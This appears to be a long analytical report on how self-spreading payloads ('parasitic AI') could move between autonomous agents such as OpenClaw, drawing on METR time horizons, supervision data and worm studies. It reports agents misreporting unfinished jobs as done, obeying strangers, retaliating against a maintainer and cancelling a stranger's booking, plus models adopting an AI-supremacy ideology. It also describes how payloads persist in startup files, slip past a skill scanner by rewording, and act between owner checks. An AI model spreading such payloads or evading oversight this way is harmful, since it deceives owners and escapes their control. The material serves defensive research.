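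The eight hours measure how hard the task is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. This horizon limits how ambitious a job the host can do for a payload. The two hours are how long the host runs unattended, and it can contact other agents during that time. The 60 hours are the time between human checks, so the payload has that long to act before anyone might remove it. But after the assistant finishes the website, the other 58 hours help the payload only if something starts the assistant again, such as an incoming email or a schedule.

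### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
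2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Reviewers examine attempts that look like cheating and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 of them, in about 80 families of similar tasks.

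The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80 percent when (t/h)^k equals one quarter. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours if k is 1, but only about 1.6 hours if k is 0.6.

In METR's sense, a long task is one that can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Emailing a payload to a thousand agents is likewise a very short task, repeated. Copying never needed a long time horizon, and the payloads of 2024 spread among models with horizons of a few minutes. A longer horizon helps with plans in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

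### From a few minutes to more than sixteen hours

Most of the estimates below come from a revision in which METR enlarged its set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The rows up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting.

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
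| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 to 6 minutes | 3 to 12 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
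| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Above 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, 89 days for those released since 2024, and 196 days for those released since 2019.

The growth surprised even people who study it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, but doesn't take that figure literally.

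METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. After it revised its tasks, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and people had been timed completing only five of those. When a model passes most of the long tasks, METR also has little evidence of what the model can't do.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), with results from new tests that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A host would therefore be better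 at following a payload's instructions to write working code than its instructions to devise a good strategy.

### What the trend implies for December 2027

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and keeps doubling every 131 days. By December 2027, 609 days later, it would be

16 × 2^(609/131) ≈ 400 hours,

or ten working weeks. With a doubling time of 196 days the answer is about 140 hours, and with 89 days it is about 1,800.

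This forecast depends more on the choice of trend than on the original measurements. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would put the forecast between about 300 and 570 hours.

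It is harder to judge whether the fast trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same data, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. AI companies started with little of this training, so they could multiply it without spending much. They can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets, so the essay predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It adds that AI could speed up AI research enough to make growth faster instead.

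Some of the early growth may also have required less improvement than it suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-4o was in that range in 2024, and a model could cross all of it by improving slightly. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure in particular. The 131-day trend seems a fair middle estimate, though nobody has tested it near 400 hours.

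### Why 400 hours would not mean ten weeks of dependable work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR has acknowledged: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. These are serious omissions for estimating what a parasitic AI could do, because its plans depend on other agents, some of which will refuse, and one clumsy message can alert an owner.

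Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the job, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the results. It also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR says that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. A payload that has its hosts record what worked has no such reviewers, so its notes could fill up with false reports of success.

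Reliability is also a problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and that the 80 percent horizons are much shorter. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that after o3 the 80 percent horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower growth, while the 50 percent horizon grew much faster. One suggested explanation is that measurement noise inflated the latest 50 percent figures.

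Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much worse at real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates suggest a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours, though the company's models do far better on tests. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

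*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 percent success. Projections onto METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam derived the projections from a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's measurements. The kinds of task also differ, and some research tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. If a 33-fold gap persists, a measured horizon of 400 hours would correspond to about 12 hours of ordinary work.

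### Agents that run in the background

A coding agent can work in the background while its owner does something else. It opens files, writes code, runs tests and reads the errors, then repeats this until the tests pass or it gets stuck. These agents are the best-documented group of possible hosts. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. By then, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

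A scheduled agent doesn't need long sessions. Its harness starts it at set times, or when an email arrives, and it may finish within a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found several such jobs in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, the actions that agents take through their software. Some agents checked the health of computer systems, some sent meeting reminders, and others watched an inbox for urgent messages. Claude rated these groups 7.5 to 8 out of 10 for autonomy and less than 2 for risk.

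The low risk scores reflect what could go wrong in ordinary use. But an agent that reads email from strangers all night with nobody present is an excellent host for a parasitic AI if it can also send messages. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse bring this kind of unattended work to people who have never used a coding tool.

In an agent team, one person runs several agents at once, or one agent starts others and divides the work among them. OpenAI's researchers, who are unusually heavy users, each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day by October 2026, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work, so 5.7 of them is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running continuously. More than two-thirds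 of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 percent ran at least 16.

Few other people could afford this much agent time. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. The totals also don't show how long any one agent worked before a person looked at it.

### How often people look

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how long agents work alone. It measured turns in Claude Code, each of which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

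The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust and the product were also changing, and that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. METR's results are consistent with the second point. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent works four times as fast, a 45-minute turn covers about three hours of human work, which is less than the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

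People also changed how they supervised the agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

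Experienced users therefore seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent doing its task badly, but it is less suited to catching a payload, because most of the common reasons for interrupting concerned the owner's job. In 32 percent of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few people would have a reason to stop a host that does its owner's work quickly and well.

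The agent can also bring its owner back by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 11 percent of these stops, it asked for approval before taking an action. A host that stops to ask about an odd instruction exposes the payload to its owner. But this protection may weaken as models need less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

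Other people's agents, which use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, are harder to observe. Claude rated 73 percent of their tool calls as having some human involvement, but Anthropic found that it tends to overestimate this. The share fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That low rate is reassuring about damage but less so about copying, since an agent that makes 500 calls a day would still take four irreversible actions daily.

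In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff still had to step in more than half the time on agent jobs of four to eight hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

All of Anthropic's figures on turns come from interactive sessions with a programming tool, and they end in early 2026. They leave out agents that run on a schedule, whose owners may check on them once a day or only when something breaks.

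### What a payload gains

A host that works while its owner is away can contact more agents. In the earlier example, with four contacts a day and an infection rate of 5 percent, the reproduction number was 2. If the agent made those contacts in an eight-hour day and now works around the clock at the same rate, it contacts 12 agents a day and the reproduction number rises to 6. An owner who checks the agent's memory every evening and clears the payload on the first day lowers the number to 12 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.6.

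If a team of 16 agents shares a folder, one infected agent can reach the other 15 without sending anything outside the team. The payload may then spread through the team quickly, but one owner controls all 16 agents and can clear them together. The team's effect on R depends on whether any of its agents also writes to other people's agents.

A host that can handle longer tasks can carry out more of a payload's plan in one session. At four times human speed, an agent takes four hours to do a job that takes a person 16, so a host could start after its owner goes to bed and finish before morning. The payload could do harm in that session without persistent memory, but it would need memory, or a message to another agent, to survive beyond it.

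Low reliability hampers a parasitic AI less than it hampers an owner, because many hosts can attempt the same job. Suppose a plan has three stages and a host completes each one half the time. A single host has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³) of finishing the plan. If 20 hosts try independently, the chance that at least one finishes is 93 percent (1 − 0.875²⁰).

However, hosts that run the same model don't succeed or fail independently. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra hosts would help only with that last group. Each failure also leaves traces that an owner might find.

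A more competent host can store and pass on a payload that a weaker one would garble. Agents running DeepSeek V3.2, for example, never managed to record a payload in memory. As more people run agents, each message also becomes more likely to reach an agent. In early 2024, very few of Morris II's emails would have reached one.

Being able to work alone for longer, and more skilfully, does not make an agent more willing to host a payload. The skill that lets an agent find a fault in a large program may also let it notice that a paragraph in a supplier's email is unrelated to its job, and a demanding task may also protect an agent somewhat. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-4o's greater competence both helped and hindered the payload. METR's tests measure only whether an agent finishes its task, so a longer time horizon is evidence of what a host could do for a payload, but only weak evidence of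 how many agents will become hosts.

### To the end of 2028

The table's last METR measurement of a single model's horizon, above 16 hours in April 2026, is already out of date. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the best models would reach about 58 hours in December 2026 and about 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, at the end of 2028. If growth slows to one doubling every 196 days, they would reach about 550 hours at the end of 2028. Dividing both end-of-2028 figures by Naam's 33, a rough allowance for messier work and higher reliability, gives a range of 17 to 97 hours.

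The time between checks will probably grow more slowly, because it depends on people's habits. If the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns double in length every year from 45 minutes in January 2026, they will last about six hours at the end of 2028. Owners already leave scheduled agents alone for whole nights and weekends, and can't leave them much longer without losing track of the work. Even the low estimate of 17 hours of human work would take a fast agent only four or five hours. By 2028, most hosts will probably be competent enough to finish a substantial job for a payload before their owners next look. A check will then protect an owner only if it covers what the agent did besides its assigned task.

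## Early 2026: always-on agents combine memory, tools and accounts

By late 2025, owners could get agents with memory, computer use, connected accounts or long unattended runs, but usually in separate products. OpenClaw combined them in one free, open-source program. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it went through several names, including WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It became famous in late January 2026, after a post on the technology site Hacker News. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the project attracted 2 million visitors and millions of installations within days. Mac Minis sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine to run an agent day and night. In February, Willison (2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

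### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is a harness without a model of its own. The owner installs it on a computer, connects a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes its parts in detail. Several startup files hold the agent's personality, its operating rules and facts about its owner. The harness puts them into the context window on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own rules. Other files hold long-term memories and daily logs. Before compaction, the harness prompts the agent to save anything important.

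The agent can also start working without a message from its owner. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" feature runs the model every 30 minutes by default and instructs it to work through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a short code that the owner never sees. Both owners and agents can schedule jobs for particular times.

While running, the agent can execute almost any command on the computer through a shell, and it can message people and other agents on more than 50 platforms. Skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, add more abilities. In early 2026, ClawHub scanned new skills for malware but didn't require anyone to review them.

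An email that arrives at night can therefore reach the model at the next heartbeat. Before its owner wakes up, the agent can copy part of the email into a startup file, run a command and message someone else's agent.

### A forum for agents

On January 28, 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where only agents were supposed to post. An owner directs an agent to a file of instructions, and the agent registers itself. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (2026), the site recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to read the feed, answer comments and vote. An OpenClaw agent that follows this recommendation reads text from strangers throughout the day.

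Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta confirmed on March 10 that it was buying the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) counted only 181,585 agents that posted or commented over nearly five months. The site became famous for posts in which agents seemed to plan conversations away from human eyes, but CNBC reported that people seemed to be directing each post.

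Four days after Moltbook launched, reporters revealed that it had left its database open to the public. Anyone could take an agent's key and post as that agent. Moltbook secured the database and replaced all the keys.

### Which limits loosened at once

OpenClaw loosened five of the nine limits directly: persistence, reach, authority, running time and accurate copying.

| Limit | An OpenClaw agent in early 2026 | Change from the assistants of 2024 |
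|---|---|---|
| Context window | Depends on the model; startup files use some of it on every turn | Looser, because of newer models |
| Persistence | Startup files, memories and logs that the agent can edit | Much looser |
| Reach | A shell, a browser and more than 50 messaging platforms | Much looser |
| Authority | By default, all files, credentials and services on the owner's machine | Much looser |
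| Running time | A heartbeat every 30 minutes, and scheduled jobs | Much looser |
| Competence | Depends on the model; skills add to it | Looser, mainly because of newer models |
| Willingness | Depends on the model and the owner's written rules | No clear change |
| Accurate copying | A host can pass on a link or a skill instead of retyping text | Looser |
| Continued service | The owner can switch providers or run a model locally | Somewhat looser |

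Loosening several limits together has a larger effect than the table suggests, because the factors in the reproduction number (R) multiply. Heartbeats and messaging accounts increase the number of contacts. Links and skills raise the infection rate, and startup files keep the payload in place longer. If each of these three factors doubles, R rises eightfold.

### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 under the name *ClawWorm*, tested whether a payload could spread through this combination. The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on a single computer. The agents shared no files and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a new one, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. Nobody intervened during a trial, and the researchers reset the agents between trials.

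A host could spread the payload by one of three routes, which were sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill from ClawHub or writing the payload out in a chat message. The payload contained instructions for the new agent to collect information about its computer, waste computing power or fetch further orders from a server. The study included 50 trials for each combination of route, instructed task and model, for a total of 2,250.

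A trial counted as a success only if the payload got into the startup file, the agent carried out the aim after a restart, and the agent then passed the payload on while answering a harmless prompt. The table shows the percentage of trials that met all three conditions.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
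| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

Skills worked best overall, probably because installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions. GLM-5 resisted most links and chat messages but accepted nine out of ten skills. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

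The overall figure of 63 percent understates the infection rate, because infection doesn't require the new agent to carry out the payload's aim. Averaged over the five models, agents passed the payload on in about 73 percent of trials. Kimi K2.5 stored it in 65 percent of trials, passed it on in 55 percent and carried out its aim in 48 percent. An agent that spreads a payload without acting on it gives its owner less reason to investigate.

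Repeated attempts made compliance much more likely. DeepSeek V3.2 complied on the first attempt in 54 percent of trials and within three attempts in 78 percent. For Kimi K2.5, the rate rose from 22 to 40 percent. A model that usually refuses is therefore less protected when a host can keep asking.

The figures suggest that success depended on the payload's aim, although the researchers conclude that it didn't. Payloads meant to collect information succeeded in 69 percent of trials, and those meant to fetch further orders succeeded in 57 percent. For GLM-5, when the payload arrived in a chat message, the rates were 62 and 16 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that models resist more harmful aims more strongly.

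Once the payload was in a startup file, it stayed there. In 90 further tests with five restarts each, no agent ever removed it.

### Hops, and a different harness

The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Each hop succeeded 96 percent of the time with skills, 86 percent with web pages and 74 percent with chat messages. If hops succeed or fail independently, about 82 percent of skill chains would complete all five, compared with 22 percent of chat-message chains.

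The difference came mostly from rewording. In a chat message, the model had to write the payload out again at each hop, and the text gradually became weaker. For example, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions about the startup file became vaguer. Hosts that sent a link or recommended a skill didn't have to rewrite anything.

However, exact copying makes the attack easier to contain, because every host in those chains points to the same page or package. Removing it stops new infections by that route, but agents that already have the payload in their startup files would still need cleaning.

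The researchers also tested Hermes Agent, an independently developed harness, to see whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes checks each skill against more than 65 rules before installing it, and loads the skill's full text only when the agent calls for it. The scanner blocked all the original payloads, but every one got through after the researchers rewrote it. The attack then succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials with MiniMax M2.5, compared with 91 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes's design made infection harder, but a scanner that looks for known patterns can't reliably catch the same request in different words.

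The payload would probably spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop in a real network, as the researchers themselves expect. The simulated channel had no unrelated conversations to distract the agents, and no people who might ask why one agent wanted another to edit its rules. All the agents also had default settings.

### Warnings, restrictions and sandboxes

The researchers then tested defences on four of the models. With no defence, attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time across all four. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 percent. A rule that outside text is data and never an instruction brought it to 53 percent, and an explicit ban on changing startup files at a stranger's request brought it to 37 percent.

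These results are much worse than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose short warning made agents almost immune. Part of the reason may be that the hosts in *AgentWorm* could argue and try again. The payload also ended up in the same file as the warning, where the model had no basis for giving either priority. When the two conflicted, it tended to follow the more concrete instructions.

OpenClaw can also restrict which shell commands an agent may run. This restriction prevented the payload from carrying out any of the three aims, but agents still stored it in 75 percent of trials and passed it on in 70 percent. Agents edit their files through a separate tool, which the restriction doesn't cover. An owner who blocks dangerous commands could therefore have an agent that does no visible harm but still infects other agents.

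Sandboxing stopped the attack completely. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools inside a container, an isolated environment that it discards when the session ends. The agent may still write the payload into what looks like its startup file, but the change disappears with the container. The researchers ran few trials because the outcome doesn't depend on what the model decides.

Almost nobody seemed to use either control. On April 27, 2026, the researchers collected the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, 3 restricted commands and none turned on the sandbox. The 82 included 36 backups of configurations that people had actually run. None of the 36 used either control, though 29 required a login to reach the agent. Their owners had guarded against someone breaking in, but the payload arrives in a message that the agent is supposed to read.

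People who publish their settings may not be typical, and with only 36 backups, the true share of owners who sandbox their agents could be as high as 10 percent. Owners probably neglect such protections largely because they are inconvenient. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before giving up on the approval system.

### Spread between different harnesses

*AgentWorm* needed a rewritten payload for Hermes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tested whether a single payload could pass between different harnesses unchanged. The researchers used three open-source harnesses, left unnamed to give the developers time to fix the problem. On a closed testbed, the payload completed three hops within each harness and three hops along a chain that mixed them. After the first message, scheduled waking triggered each step without any human action. With OpenClaw's default heartbeat,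 each hop would wait at most half an hour, so three hops would take at most about an hour and a half.

The researchers also wrote a program that reads a harness's source code and traces which stored files reach the model. It found 31 such files across the three harnesses, which insert 26 into the user's part of the input and 5 into the standing instructions. Payloads worked better in the user's part. The researchers suggest that training teaches models to act on this text right away and to treat the standing instructions as background. The user's part also comes immediately before the reply. If these explanations are right, a checklist that the agent reads at every heartbeat is a more dangerous place for a payload than a file about its personality.

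It is still unclear how much position matters, because the study gives the two rates only as "high" and "lower". Payloads in standing instructions can still work often. In *AgentWorm*, agents carried out payloads from a startup file after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route. The position test is therefore evidence that position affects how often payloads work, but not that it decides whether they work. The study's comparison of models is also narrow. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied every time, but both are small models and neither was recent in May 2026.

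Sandboxing may be less effective than its good result suggests, because in a test of permissions, agents that could send messages but not write files still passed the payload on, although they didn't keep it. *AgentWorm* checked for spreading only after a restart, when a sandbox would have discarded the payload. A sandboxed agent with messaging accounts could probably still relay a payload once, during the session in which it arrived. Sandboxing therefore cuts d from weeks to minutes or hours, which matters a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the number of new hosts all the way to zero.

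As a defence, the researchers propose that the harness label any file affected by text from a stranger, and refuse to load that file while the agent can send messages, run commands or change its memory. An agent that has just read outside text also loses those powers until something other than the model clears it. The researchers prove that this breaks the cycle, provided the harness checks every read and labels every affected file. In one of the three harnesses, the defence blocked all their attacks.

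They report that ordinary work continued undisturbed. But taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant from replying to a stranger's email, which is a large part of what people want from an assistant. So the defence depends on how easily owners can clear the label and whether they would start clearing it without checking.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and email account and could talk on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several agents also reported finishing jobs they had not finished.

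In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and confirmed twice, Ash reset its whole email setup and lost access to its own mail. The researcher, a stranger to the agent, steered it just by talking to it, without a hidden payload.

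The study also found an obstacle to parasitic AI. OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled jobs gave agents the means to run unattended for weeks, but the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal unless someone told them to, and asked for instructions instead. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly, and its owner needed several days to correct this. A payload would therefore have had to supply a workable routine as well as a goal. Longer time horizons have probably weakened this obstacle since early 2026.

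The study gives no failure rates because the researchers only wanted to find out what could go wrong. They also gave the agents unrestricted shell access and let strangers talk to them, against OpenClaw's advice that each agent should serve one trusted person.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Ordinary attacks on OpenClaw began almost immediately. Many owners had left their agent's control panel open to the internet. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported on a February scan that found 40,214 such installations. An attacker could take full control of 12,812 of the machines through flaws that OpenClaw had fixed in late January, because most owners had not yet installed the fixes. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) records that attackers exploited systems like these. According to TechRadar's *How to safely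 experiment with OpenClaw*, the security company Bitdefender found that about 20 percent of the skills on ClawHub, the skill marketplace, were malicious. This makes the skill route in *AgentWorm* more plausible, since attackers already use the marketplace for simpler attacks.

Some agents caused trouble without an attacker. Willison (2026) describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that offered a code change to the charting library Matplotlib. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In August, Willison quoted another agent that had cancelled a stranger's reservation on an Australian gym's website, moving the agent's owner up the waiting list.

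*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) classified reported OpenClaw security failures by type. Problems with access and permissions made up 35 percent, exposed data 18 percent and injection 17 percent. In one report, an agent began sending Discord and Instagram messages without its owner's permission. People report the failures they notice, so these figures probably undercount injection, and would undercount a payload that spreads quietly even more.

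*When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity and two dedicated spam campaigns on Moltbook. Other researchers have searched Moltbook posts for ideas that spread from agent to agent. But none of the break-ins, the malicious skills or the two misbehaving agents involved a payload that moved from host to host through startup files, as in *AgentWorm*. That has happened only on closed testbeds, with agents that researchers controlled.

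### OpenClaw and Moltbook in late 2026

The number of active OpenClaw agents is uncertain. *AgentWorm* cites a figure of more than 40,000 for April 2026, based on the project's own usage data. But *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that a scan on March 31 found 63,070 live installations exposed to the internet, which should be only a fraction of the total. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed installations at about the same time. The scans use different methods to recognize OpenClaw, and the project's own data probably miss many users. All these counts predate a major new version that made OpenClaw easier to install.

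OpenClaw 2.0 detects the AI subscriptions and models already on a user's computer and lets several people share one agent session, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Sharing is useful for families and teams, but it also exposes the agent to text from more people.

OpenClaw's control panel now accepts connections only from the owner's own computer unless the owner sets up a login, and OpenClaw publishes a stricter configuration that owners can copy. But in September 2026, its documentation still listed sandboxing, the setting that stopped *AgentWorm*, as off by default, with commands running directly on the owner's machine without asking for approval.

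In June, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compared OpenClaw with two variants and found that none of the three checked signatures on skills or kept credentials in a protected store. SeClaw, a variant built for security, had 8 of the 11 defences in the comparison, partly because it offers fewer features.

Companies have copied this combination of memory, tools and accounts. Drew reports in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* that Anthropic's agents can now take over a person's computer and accept commands through messaging apps. Many newer personal agents run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor decides how to isolate them. For the persistent agents it runs itself, OpenAI uses sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring.

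Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents on October 1, only about 4 percent more than in March, and had linked 214,000 of them to a verified human owner. Exame also found that ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the posts in a sample from June to September, compared with 6 percent when the site was new. Agents must now solve a disguised maths problem before some posts appear, and the site limits how often they can post, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Moltbook therefore gives a payload far fewer chances to reach new hosts than its registrations suggest. Email, shared documents and work chats are probably more important routes.

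How far sandboxing could hold back a payload depends on how many owners use it. If a share s of agents is sandboxed and can't become hosts, and agents mix evenly, the reproduction number becomes

R′ = R × (1 − s)

and falls below 1 once s exceeds 1 − 1/R. For the host that works around the clock in the earlier example, R is 6, so more than 83 percent of agents would need a sandbox. Suppose 1 percent have one in December 2026 and the share doubles every year because careful owners turn it on. By the end of 2028 it would be 4 percent, and R′ would be about 5.8. If developers instead turned sandboxing on by default and 90 percent of owners left it on, R′ would be 0.6.

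Vendors that host agents themselves can make that change without asking anyone. OpenClaw probably won't make it soon, because it kept the sandbox off for months after *AgentWorm* appeared. Another reason is that many owners install it because they want an agent that can change things on their computer.

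## Whether hosts agree to carry and copy the text

Most owners run agents without a sandbox, so the spread of a payload depends heavily on whether the model agrees to carry and copy it. AI companies can limit spread most directly by reducing this willingness, because they choose what to train their models to refuse. Willingness is closely tied to accurate copying, since a host may agree to pass on an idea but change it in the process.

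*Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, examines both limits. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because agents that adopt it pass it on. Claude models refused to write mind viruses, so the researchers had Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, write candidate texts. They measured how well each text spread, and Kimi then produced variations on the best. A typical first attempt would probably spread less well than the texts in the results, which had been through several rounds of this selection.

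### A team of six coding agents

In the first experiment, six agents shared a computer and a list of programming tasks. The researchers put the payload in one agent's standing instructions. That agent could only send private messages, while the other five could also write files and run commands. After each agent had taken 30 turns, a language model graded every agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, meaning its file clearly argued for the payload's ideology.

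Two of the ideologies were fairly harmless and concerned the welfare of whales and of AI systems. One of the others called for the supremacy of AI over humans, and the other for the supremacy of one country over the rest. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 32B and DeepSeek V3.2 all took up AI supremacy, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. DeepSeek's failure to record a payload, mentioned earlier, happened only with the AI welfare ideology.

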